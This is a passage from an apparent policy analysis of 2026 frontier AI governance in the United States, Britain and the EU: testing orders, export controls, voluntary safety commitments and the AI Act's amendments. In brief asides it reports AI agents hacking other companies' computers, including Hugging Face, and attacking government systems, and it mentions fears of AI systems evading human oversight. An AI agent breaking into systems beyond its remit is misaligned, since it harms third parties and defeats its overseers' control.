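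David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had reached him first. According to Politico, as relayed by Gizmodo and Kahn, Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating, that federal review could slow them down and give China an edge, and that a later administration could easily make the voluntary system compulsory. Earlier that week, he had reportedly told officials he would not oppose the order.

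Accounts differ on the part played by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that build competing models. The Washington Post reported that their calls helped persuade Trump not to sign the order. Musk replied that "I still don't know what was in that executive order" and that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta said the same of Zuckerberg, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) places all three men's conversations with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, which leaves the sequence of events unclear. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the three succeeded by appealing to officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

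OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated that they favoured the voluntary system. But other companies had pushed to cut the window to 14 days, according to The Information's reporting in the Gulf News article.

There are other explanations for the postponement. One source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Some of Nextgov's sources said several chief executives could not attend. Agencies were also quarrelling over who should test models, and people in the industry wondered why the Treasury had such a large role.

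An objection to regulation or a quarrel between agencies may explain why Trump put off the signing, but they explain the later edit less well. A president who objected to any regulation would have dropped the order, and a quarrel between agencies would have moved duties around rather than shortened a deadline. The only substantial change was a shorter review. Industry representatives had argued that a longer timeline would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026), and Sacks and Trump tied that complaint to China. In no other American episode does the competitiveness argument appear so close to a change in a particular clause. The argument worked mainly as a complaint about delay, which officials answered by shortening the review. The evidence cannot separate the China argument from ordinary commercial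 interest, because a company wants to sell its products sooner whether or not it has a Chinese rival.

Officials had already decided to make the order voluntary before the lobbying in May. The draft that Sacks objected to disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", consistent with the administration's opposition to binding AI rules since its first week. The lobbying also left in place the risk that a future president might turn the procedure into a requirement. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works at BGR, concluded that Sacks may have won the battle over delay but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document.

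A 90-day wait before release need not have cost the United States most of its lead, even if its rivals are about four months behind, as an estimate attributed to Anton Leicht has it. The order concerned release, not development, so a developer could have kept using the model internally and training its successor while the government examined it. The developer would have lost early sales and its customers some months of use, which are real losses but not the same as a rival catching up.

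Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, raised a more practical objection about the testers' workload. He pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. If all six had qualified and each had stayed with the government for the full 90 days, officials would have had about six models in hand at any time. At 30 days, they would have had about two. This argument doesn't depend on China, and it is a decent case for a shorter window or more testers.

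### Export controls in June

Ten days after Trump signed an order that did not authorise licensing, his Commerce Department used export controls to impose a licence requirement, which led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had identified potential vulnerabilities that could allow misuse. The ban on access by foreign nationals covered those inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, because export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export.

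Executive Order 14409's promise not to create a licensing system did not prevent this. The clause says only that the testing section does not authorize one, and a later clause preserves any powers agencies already had.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. In a letter that Reuters saw, he said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments. Anthropic had thus accepted duties that Congress had never enacted and that bound none of its competitors. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

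This time, rivalry with China was a reason for restriction. Officials warned that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries might misuse the models, and CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. In May, Trump's reason for leaving companies alone had been the American lead, but in June his administration disrupted a leading company's best products for 18 days because it feared that rivals would get hold of American capabilities. Competitiveness framing can therefore tighten controls or loosen them, depending on whether officials worry more about giving away their advantage or about losing speed.

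Two legal scholars, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), had predicted something similar in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. They argued after the cancelled ceremony that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise under political pressure when a serious threat arrived, which they called "a recipe for overreach". By 12 June Trump had signed the order, but agencies still had seven weeks to design the framework it called for. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how well that framework might handle a dangerous model.

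### A testing framework that few could read

The framework was due on 1 August. Two days later an official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House went through it on 4 August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that officials had no plans to publish it.

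Two days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller developers were unhappy. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework. In their letter, which ARI (2026) published, the groups praised the administration's efforts but insisted that rules for reviewing frontier systems "must be public".

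Some of the secrecy is justified, because a published test of hacking ability would show attackers what to try and let developers train their models to pass it. But that does not explain the secrecy about how long agencies may keep a model, how they choose trusted partners, or what happens after a bad result. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that combining a classified test with a government role in choosing partners would let officials favor some companies over others. Companies that cannot read the rules have more reason to worry about this than companies that took part in the discussions.

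In July the Congressional Research Service had identified three possible weaknesses in the voluntary design: major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. Agencies may have dealt with some of these in the framework, but outsiders cannot tell.

### The September commitments

Pressure grew again in September, this time because of accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into other companies' computers, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Many leading developers, most prominently Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had joined calls to slow frontier development. Congressional elections were five weeks away, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll found widespread worry that AI companies were not doing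 enough to prevent harm.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a set of safety commitments at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives the document's title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", though news reports call it an accord or a pact. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, which later reports list as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

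The commitments set up four layers of checks:

- **Technical controls** to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and to stop it from breaking into other systems.
- **Internal oversight** by staff with enough authority to act on what the controls show.
- **Independent auditors** to assess whether systems work as their designers meant them to.
- **A board committee**, independent of management, to review the company's reports on its controls.

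The commitments are broader in scope than the June order, which covers only hacking ability. They also deal with alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, and so bring back part of the concern about losing control of AI that had dropped out of federal policy. They revive outside audits too, which California's legislators had removed from SB 53 before Newsom signed it.

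The agreement carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Companies will hire their own auditors, who may hesitate to displease a client. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Zuckerberg described the commitments as a start.

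Meta and xAI signed, although press reports had named their leaders among the opponents of the May draft. The two companies may find it easier to accept an auditor they hire themselves than an intelligence agency with early access to their models. None of the four layers limits the speed of development. Even Amodei spoke of the race after the meeting, saying the companies had to work together to win it "and win safely".

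The September document set no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to some deadlines with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force's name avoids the term "artificial intelligence", which Trump had told agencies to stop using. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December each company must form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

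The deadlines are still voluntary, and there is none for finishing the audits. The auditors will also arrive a month before the companies must have standards for them to check against. That could be useful if the auditors help write the standards, but an audit against rules the client has just written for itself is a weak test. The dates improve on September in one way, because the public can now see whether a company has missed one.

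### Congress and the states

Only Congress can make any of this a lasting national duty, and by the end of September it had not agreed on a bill. Duball reports that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, although his White House had published a national legislative framework in March. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete, and called consensus "elusive".

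Members of Congress had several proposals to debate. In the week that Trump signed the order, a bipartisan group released a discussion draft that would create a federal framework for AI governance and temporarily preempt certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Discussion drafts are released for comment and have no legal force. The Congressional Research Service's July survey lists the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft that covers transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models, and the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

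These drafts are hard to classify because they combine federal duties with preemption. A national testing requirement would be stronger than anything in California or New York, but a national transparency rule that suspended stricter state laws could leave the country with weaker rules than before. A temporary suspension would at least let states resume regulating if they found the federal rule inadequate.

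The administration meanwhile treated state AI laws unevenly. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. But Semafor's sources said in May that the White House had given OpenAI approval to seek state rules, despite Trump's earlier threats against states that regulated AI. If they are right, the White House did not oppose state AI laws in general.

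### The case for voluntary testing

Supporters of the June order can argue that a voluntary system is better. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets working "hand-in-hand" with industry against Biden's "top-down" approach. A president can also set up a voluntary programme in two months without waiting for Congress. Tests of hacking ability go out of date quickly, and agencies can revise them faster than legislators can amend a statute. Developers who trust the testers may show them more than a law would require, and the leading developers were already submitting models to CAISI before the order.

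Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the voluntary draft was worth signing despite its drawbacks. They accepted that a 90-day window is a serious burden in a fast-moving industry and that critics could reasonably doubt whether early government access is worth it. They also called the draft about as modest a measure as the government could write, and complained that under this administration voluntary action is the upper limit of frontier policy rather than the minimum.

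The value of a voluntary programme depends largely on whether the developers who most need testing take part. Companies that take part release their models later than those that don't, so the programme puts more careful companies at a disadvantage against both American and Chinese competitors. Making testing a condition of market access would remove the domestic disadvantage and also bind Chinese companies that sell in the United States. With a 30-day window, the remaining delay relative to China would be short, so competition with China is a weak reason to prefer a voluntary rule to a compulsory one of the same length.

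Developers' cooperation so far is also poor evidence that the voluntary design works, because since June they have all known that the Commerce Department can cut off their foreign users at short notice. That threat puts some of the pressure of a compulsory rule on companies that volunteer, without the published standard or fixed time limit that a good law would provide. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how Anthropic's suspension may affect compliance across the industry.

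A voluntary programme is easier to defend as a first stage, in which agencies learn how long useful tests take and which results should worry them. Sacks feared that voluntary testing would become compulsory, and someone who wants binding rules could support the order for the same reason. But the order sets no review date and no procedure for dealing with a developer that refuses. If one does refuse, officials could use the export ban, as they have already shown they are willing to do.

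## Britain: the frontier AI law that was promised and not introduced

Britain's Labour government planned to require the kind of pre-release testing that the United States has left voluntary. Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By early December 2026, the party had changed its prime minister but had not introduced a bill to do this. A change of governing party explains much of what happened to Biden's order in the United States, but it cannot explain the delay in Britain, because Labour both made the promise and put it off.

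### The planned bill

The new government repeated the promise in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, the government's list of planned laws, which the monarch reads out to open a session of Parliament. It said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. That wording committed ministers to very little. They set no date, and none of the roughly 40 bills they listed that day was about AI.

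The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, made the plan more definite at a Financial Times conference in November. Leading developers had agreed around the time of the 2023 Bletchley summit to let governments test their models. Kyle said the law would make such agreements binding and put the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, at arm's length from ministers. According to the Guardian, ministers wanted a short bill, ready by Christmas, that would require companies to give the institute large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, for testing.

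The proposed bill was modest compared with California's SB 1047, since neither Kyle nor the Guardian described any power to block a release. It resembled the American testing scheme of June 2026, except that companies could not have refused to take part. Nearly all those companies were American or, like London-based Google DeepMind, owned by an American company, in its case Alphabet. The bill would therefore have had to work mainly as a condition of access to the British market, and its force would have depended on how much developers wanted British customers.

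### "AI maker or AI taker?"

Prime Minister Keir Starmer made the competitiveness argument for Britain on 13 January 2025 in his *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Starmer, 2025). He said that some countries would make AI breakthroughs and export them while others would import them, and asked whether Britain would be an "AI maker or AI taker". He called the contest "the global race of our lives" and told frontier companies that he wanted Britain to be the best state partner for them in the world.

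Starmer did not mention the promised bill. He praised the previous government for setting up the AI Safety Institute and said that Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it". This is a sensible general rule but a poor reason to postpone this bill, whose main purpose was to guarantee that the government could test AI.

The slogan also conflates buying a technology from abroad with having no say over it. Britain imports many of its medicines, but its regulator still decides which ones companies may sell there. A country that is an AI taker in Starmer's sense has to accept suppliers' terms only if it also lacks the market power or the alternatives to insist on conditions.

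Matt Clifford, the technology investor who wrote the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), proposed that Britain aim for "true national champions" at critical layers of the AI stack, the chain of products that runs from chips and data centres through models to applications. He argued that these champions would bring in money and give Britain influence over the "values, safety and governance" of future AI. Clifford called this an asymmetric bet. Britain would still benefit from its new data centres and skilled workers if AI progress slowed, whereas a country with no stake in the industry might find the important decisions made entirely abroad if progress continued.

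The claim about influence has some merit. A government can legislate for companies on its territory, buy from them and hire their former staff, and it hears about problems sooner when the engineers live nearby. But a company with an office in London still makes its final decisions in California if its parent company is there. Ministers who fear that a company will leave are also reluctant to use whatever influence they have over it. Clifford's bet looks one-sided partly because he counts the cost of investing too much but not what a government might give up to attract the industry, such as a testing law.

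Clifford himself did not treat safety as an obstacle. He counted the AI Safety Institute among the strengths that made his ambitions credible.

### From safety to security

A month later, on 14 February 2025, Kyle renamed the body the AI Security Institute. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, just after Britain declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team with the Home Office to study crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

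The loss to frontier safety policy was small. The British institute kept studying weapons, hacking and how people might lose control of advanced systems. The US Commerce Department did not include loss of control among the examples of dangers it gave when it renamed its own institute four months later. In July 2025 the British institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. People who cared about discrimination by AI systems lost more, because a well-staffed public body stopped examining it.

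Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, which was roughly true of its technical teams. But the new name suited a government that wanted good relations with the Trump administration, whose officials associated "safety" with censorship. On the same day, Kyle's department signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. The government was now seeking Anthropic as a supplier while also testing its models, and it had no legal power to require those tests.

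### How the bill slipped

The bill missed its Christmas deadline. In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed it until at least the summer to align with the Trump administration. One source said a version had existed for months but that ministers did not want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Another said there were still no firm proposals.

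In June the newspaper reported a second delay, of at least a year. Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill that would cover copyright as well as safety, and it would have to wait for the next King's Speech.

That speech, in May 2026, contained no AI bill, but it included a Regulating for Growth Bill with powers to relax existing rules so that companies could run trials of new products. This resembled the AI Growth Lab that the government had proposed in October 2025, in which companies would test AI products under supervision while regulators temporarily suspended or changed particular rules. Such trials mostly concern the use of AI in fields like health care and transport, and they can produce evidence for better regulation. They don't reduce the duties of frontier developers, who had none in Britain. But the bill indicates the government's priorities, because ministers found room in the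 new session for a law that relaxes rules and not for the one that would have added a testing duty.

Ministers never had to defend the retreat in a vote, because Parliament never had a bill to vote on.

### Competitiveness and the other causes

Lack of parliamentary time is the weakest explanation for the failure to introduce the bill. A new government with some 40 bills has to prioritise, but a short bill that binds a handful of companies needs less time than most. A crowded first session also cannot explain why the bill was missing from the next session's programme.

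Copyright explains more of the delay. In December 2024 the government proposed to let AI developers train on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out, and musicians, writers and publishers objected fiercely. In the spring of 2025 members of the House of Lords repeatedly amended a data bill to make AI companies disclose which works they had used. Any AI bill would have given them another chance to add such amendments, so Kyle had a practical reason to deal with both subjects together. But the worst of the dispute came after the government had missed its Christmas deadline, so copyright explains the redesign of June 2025 much better than it explains that first delay. The dispute was also partly about competitiveness, since the government had proposed the copyright exception to make Britain more attractive to AI developers.

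Relations with Washington fit the timing of the first delay better. Trump won the election the day before Kyle described the bill in November 2024, and by February he had revoked Biden's reporting rules. Britain wanted a trade deal and relief from tariffs. The Guardian's sources said ministers expected American displeasure, which is weaker evidence than an American demand would be, but ministers may have delayed the bill without any explicit threat. If they did so to gain American goodwill, they gained little. The two countries agreed a trade deal in May 2025 and a technology partnership in September, but the United States suspended the partnership in December over other trade disputes.

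The competitiveness argument was probably the main reason the short bill was stopped in the winter of 2024–25, when the stated worries were about companies and Washington. Copyright then made it harder to bring the bill back quickly. By May 2026 neither explanation seems sufficient, and it looks more as if officials had come to rank a testing law below growth. The evidence that competitiveness stopped the bill comes from anonymous sources, who also said the proposals were unfinished, so a government with a finished bill might have introduced it despite Trump.

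### The institute without a law

The institute did well in the meantime. The government set aside £240 million for it in the June 2025 Spending Review, and in 2026 the institute's staff examined Claude Mythos, Anthropic's powerful hacking model, before its release. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the institute had more than 100 technical specialists and was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

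This record supports a reasonable defence of the delay. Britain got early access to the most advanced models without a statute, perhaps because developers found the institute's testers useful. A legal duty might have made companies consult their lawyers first and hand over the minimum. Ministers drafting in 2024 had chatbots in mind and might have had to rewrite the law within two years to cover AI agents.

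But the same statement shows how insecure the arrangement is. Narayan said that ministers had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government "to retain access" to models before release, which they probably would not have done unless that access was in doubt. A British law would have helped if a company had been withholding access, but much less if the US government had been, as in June, when it barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Parliament cannot order an American company to break American export law.

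The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had a Labour majority, examined the same weakness in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The committee praised the institute but warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models nor any action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. It identified ten gaps in British policy. The bill planned in 2024 would have closed one, the lack of a legal power to obtain models, and might have narrowed a second, the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims. The bill would probably not have created a duty to report incidents, a power to stop a release or protection for whistleblowers, all of which the committee also found missing.

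The committee based its case largely on economic growth. It cited OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, worth up to £38 billion a year in extra output. It argued that the country will miss much of this if people do not trust AI enough to use it. It also saw testing and assurance as a possible export industry. The productivity range is wide, and trust is only one of many influences on how fast businesses adopt AI, but the argument still gives a minister who cares mainly about growth a reason to regulate.

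### A new prime minister and a late amendment

Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister by July 2026. His government broke up the department responsible for the AI bill, and peers pressed ministers on what this meant for AI funding and strategy, as Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

Pressure for a much stricter law came in September. On the 8th Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass people and escape their control. He used a procedure that lets backbenchers argue briefly for a new law, and few such bills pass without government support. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) describes an 11 September letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham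 to back the bill and to seek an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach but that ministers were exploring future interventions, according to BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, a summary of the Guardian's report.

Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan justified rejecting the ban by telling an audience at the Labour conference that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already. He said the country lacked the data centres and energy to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He also said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill."

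John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS whom Breese quotes, said this overstated the law. Developers may train on material they own or license, and those who copy without permission generally risk a civil lawsuit. A larger gap in Narayan's argument is that it deals only with building models in Britain, whereas Sobel's bill would also prohibit deploying and operating them there. When Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Copyright law may thus keep developers from training models in Britain while doing little about models they train abroad and sell in Britain.

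Narayan's tone changed within two weeks, after reports that AI agents from American companies had attacked government systems in several countries. He said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that "We will legislate wherever necessary," and told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control. He planned to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords and covers essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. The government was considering how to use the bill to get organisations to report near misses, and how to guard against AI systems that evade human oversight.

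Within days ministers tabled an amendment. Smith (2026) wrote in an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that it would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models, order them to run tests and penalise those that refused. The amendment could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model, because the law could then treat the developer as a critical supplier. This makes the amendment narrower than Smith's headline suggests. Its focus is the security of essential services, so it would probably not cover a model whose main danger was that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

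Smith opposed the amendment on competitiveness grounds. Britain has no general-purpose frontier developer and depends on American and Chinese models, so Smith argued that rules that annoy suppliers could leave British companies waiting for the best tools, including those they need to defend against hackers. Starmer had used the fear of dependence to argue for building AI at home, while Smith concluded from it that a country which already depends on others should not impose conditions on them.

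Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. Britain had no frontier AI law, so the 7% cannot show how many releases such a law would delay or block. The EU has far more digital regulation, yet its figure was only four percentage points higher. The figures also don't show how long the delays lasted or how important the models were, and a few months without the best cyber defence tool could matter more than a dozen minor delays. Smith's complaint about procedure is stronger. Ministers had two years to introduce their own bill, but instead brought in a substantial power at the last stage for major amendments, with roughly one day of debate expected.

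Parliament was still considering the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in early December. MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill would require the companies it regulates to give initial notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72. Its customer-notification duties cover data centres and IT service providers, but do not create a general reporting duty for frontier developers.

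Burnham then disclosed that hackers, probably using AI tools, had attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which has the largest budget in government. He proposed a rapid review of cyber defences in every department and called for global action. Khan (2026) reported on 1 December in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that Burnham also set out four principles for AI: human control at every level, transparency, independent verification, and getting the most benefit while reducing the risks. He did not commit to new laws, although ministers had planned in 2024 to legally require something close to independent verification.

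## The European Union: a binding law under pressure to simplify

Britain never introduced its frontier AI bill, but the European Union passed a binding law before most of the pressure against regulation built up. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties starting in stages. In 2026 EU legislators delayed the duties on sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, by 12 to 16 months. They did not change the duties on frontier models, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, began enforcing on 2 August 2026, as planned.

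### Frontier models and high-risk uses

The frontier duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and in California's SB 53. The Commission can designate other models, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

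Developers of these models must notify the Commission, test the models (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks.

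A developer does not need permission to release a model, but the Commission can demand information, examine the model, order changes and have the model withdrawn from the European market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The high-risk duties apply to certain uses of AI. The National Law Review's examples are employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement, critical infrastructure and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to manage the software's risks, check the quality of its training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the software is accurate and secure.

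Most of these duties protect people from unfair treatment or faulty products, so they fall largely outside frontier safety policy. They are still a useful comparison because the same legislators, under the same pressure and in the same year, treated two parts of one law differently. Anything that affected both parts equally cannot explain the difference.

### How the pressure built up

The competitiveness argument nearly kept the frontier duties out of the law. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned rules (Reuters, cited in Abiri), but he withdrew the threat within days. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models should follow codes of conduct, initially without penalties. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were promising developers. The European Parliament insisted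 on binding rules, and the compromise reserved the stricter duties for the most capable models.

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the most influential version of the argument in a September 2024 report requested by Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. He wrote that Europe had largely missed the internet revolution and that only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European. He counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He recommended cutting rules, but he also called for extra investment of €750 billion to €800 billion a year. Cutting rules costs governments much less, which may be one reason they took up that advice so quickly.

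The Commission abandoned the AI Liability Directive early in the push to simplify. It proposed the directive in 2022 to help people who sue over harm caused by AI. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the harmful output. On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement. On the same day US Vice President JD Vance attacked "excessive regulation" of AI at the Paris summit.

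The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, denied that it was yielding to American pressure and said Europe was cutting rules to become more competitive. Many member states also doubted that they needed the directive, because the EU had just extended its rules on defective products to software. Those rules help people injured by a faulty AI system, but not people who lose a job offer because of a biased one.

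The next dispute was over the code of practice, which independent experts drafted to explain how developers could meet the general-purpose duties. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties began. Signatories agree to report the worst incidents, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within two days. They also agree to have outsiders evaluate their most capable models, with some exceptions.

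Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI, which owns X, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act and would hold back frontier AI in Europe. The law still applies to Meta. The code is a convenient way to show compliance, and a company that rejects it has to do so by other means.

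A week before the code appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause both the frontier and the high-risk duties for two years. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that there would be "no pause". In September Draghi asked for a narrower pause. He said the code had clarified matters for model developers, but that the high-risk stage should wait until officials better understood its drawbacks.

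The Commission largely did what Draghi asked. On 19 November 2025 it published the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the Act. The high-risk duties would start once technical standards were ready, or by a final deadline if they were not. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the proposal left the Commission's powers over frontier developers unchanged. An omnibus amends several laws together, and AI was a small part of a much larger campaign. The EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, counts ten omnibus packages since February 2025, on subjects including farming, chemicals, cars and defence.

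### What legislators adopted in 2026

Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. National governments approved it on 29 June. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started.

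| Duties | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission enforcement of the frontier duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Parliament and the governments replaced the flexible timetable in the Commission's proposal with fixed dates. The Commission had also wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems in sensitive fields that they had judged not to be high-risk, but Parliament and the governments kept that requirement. They also added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

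In other places the new text is weaker than the old law. Companies now only have to take measures to help their staff understand AI, instead of ensuring that they do. The Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, although the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

The Commission's main defence of the changes, included in the EU regulation, is that they make compliance easier "without reducing the level of protection". A company that does not yet know how to comply may spend a lot of money and protect nobody. Officials may limit the Act's requirements for a product only where other EU law protects people at least as well. The Commission's AI Office also gained the power to supervise many AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, inspect their makers' premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily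 turnover.

Before the proposal appeared, 127 civil society groups and trade unions called the wider digital package, which also loosens data protection, the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. The EU's data protection authorities supported simplification in general but advised against dropping the registration duty, and legislators kept the duty.

The delay also lets more products avoid the new requirements. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. If a company starts selling a hiring tool in 2027, it can keep selling the same version after the deadline without meeting the requirements. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final compliance date, in August 2030. The original Act had a similar exemption, but companies now have 16 more months to qualify for it. Many of these tools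 may lose the exemption before long because companies update software often. Even so, the claim that protection stays the same is false for some of the people the Act was meant to protect, although the written requirements have not changed.

### Why the two parts fared differently

The official reason for the delay, a lack of technical standards and of national authorities to apply them, was a real problem. The Act's high-risk requirements are general, such as an "appropriate level of accuracy", and a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. Europe's standards bodies were supposed to finish in April 2025 and missed that date by a wide margin. Frontier developers already had the code of practice, which served much the same purpose as a standard. The late standards are therefore enough to explain why legislators treated the high-risk requirements differently from the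 rules for frontier developers, even if competition with rivals played no part.

Late standards are only part of the explanation. The Act lets the Commission write its own temporary specifications when standards are late, but the Commission chose to propose a delay instead. Late standards also cannot explain the weaker rule on staff training or the special treatment of machinery. Legislators gave competitiveness and innovation as the purpose of a related provision on standards for companies that face two sets of product rules. When negotiators reached their deal in May 2026, Marilena Raouna, speaking for the Cypriot presidency of the EU Council, said it would strengthen the EU's "digital sovereignty and overall competitiveness", according to CoinGeek's *EU lawmakers agree provisional deal on simplified AI rules*.

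The two parts also impose costs on different companies. The frontier duties bind a few developers, nearly all of them American or Chinese, while the high-risk duties will reach thousands of European manufacturers, banks, hospitals and employers. According to Osborne Clarke, a central dispute in the negotiations was over AI in products such as machinery, lifts and toys. Machinery, a major export industry in Germany and Italy, received a specific exemption. This fits an ordinary account of lobbying, in which governments listen most to companies that employ their voters.

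The frontier duties are also a condition of entering the EU market, so an American developer can avoid them only by giving up European customers.

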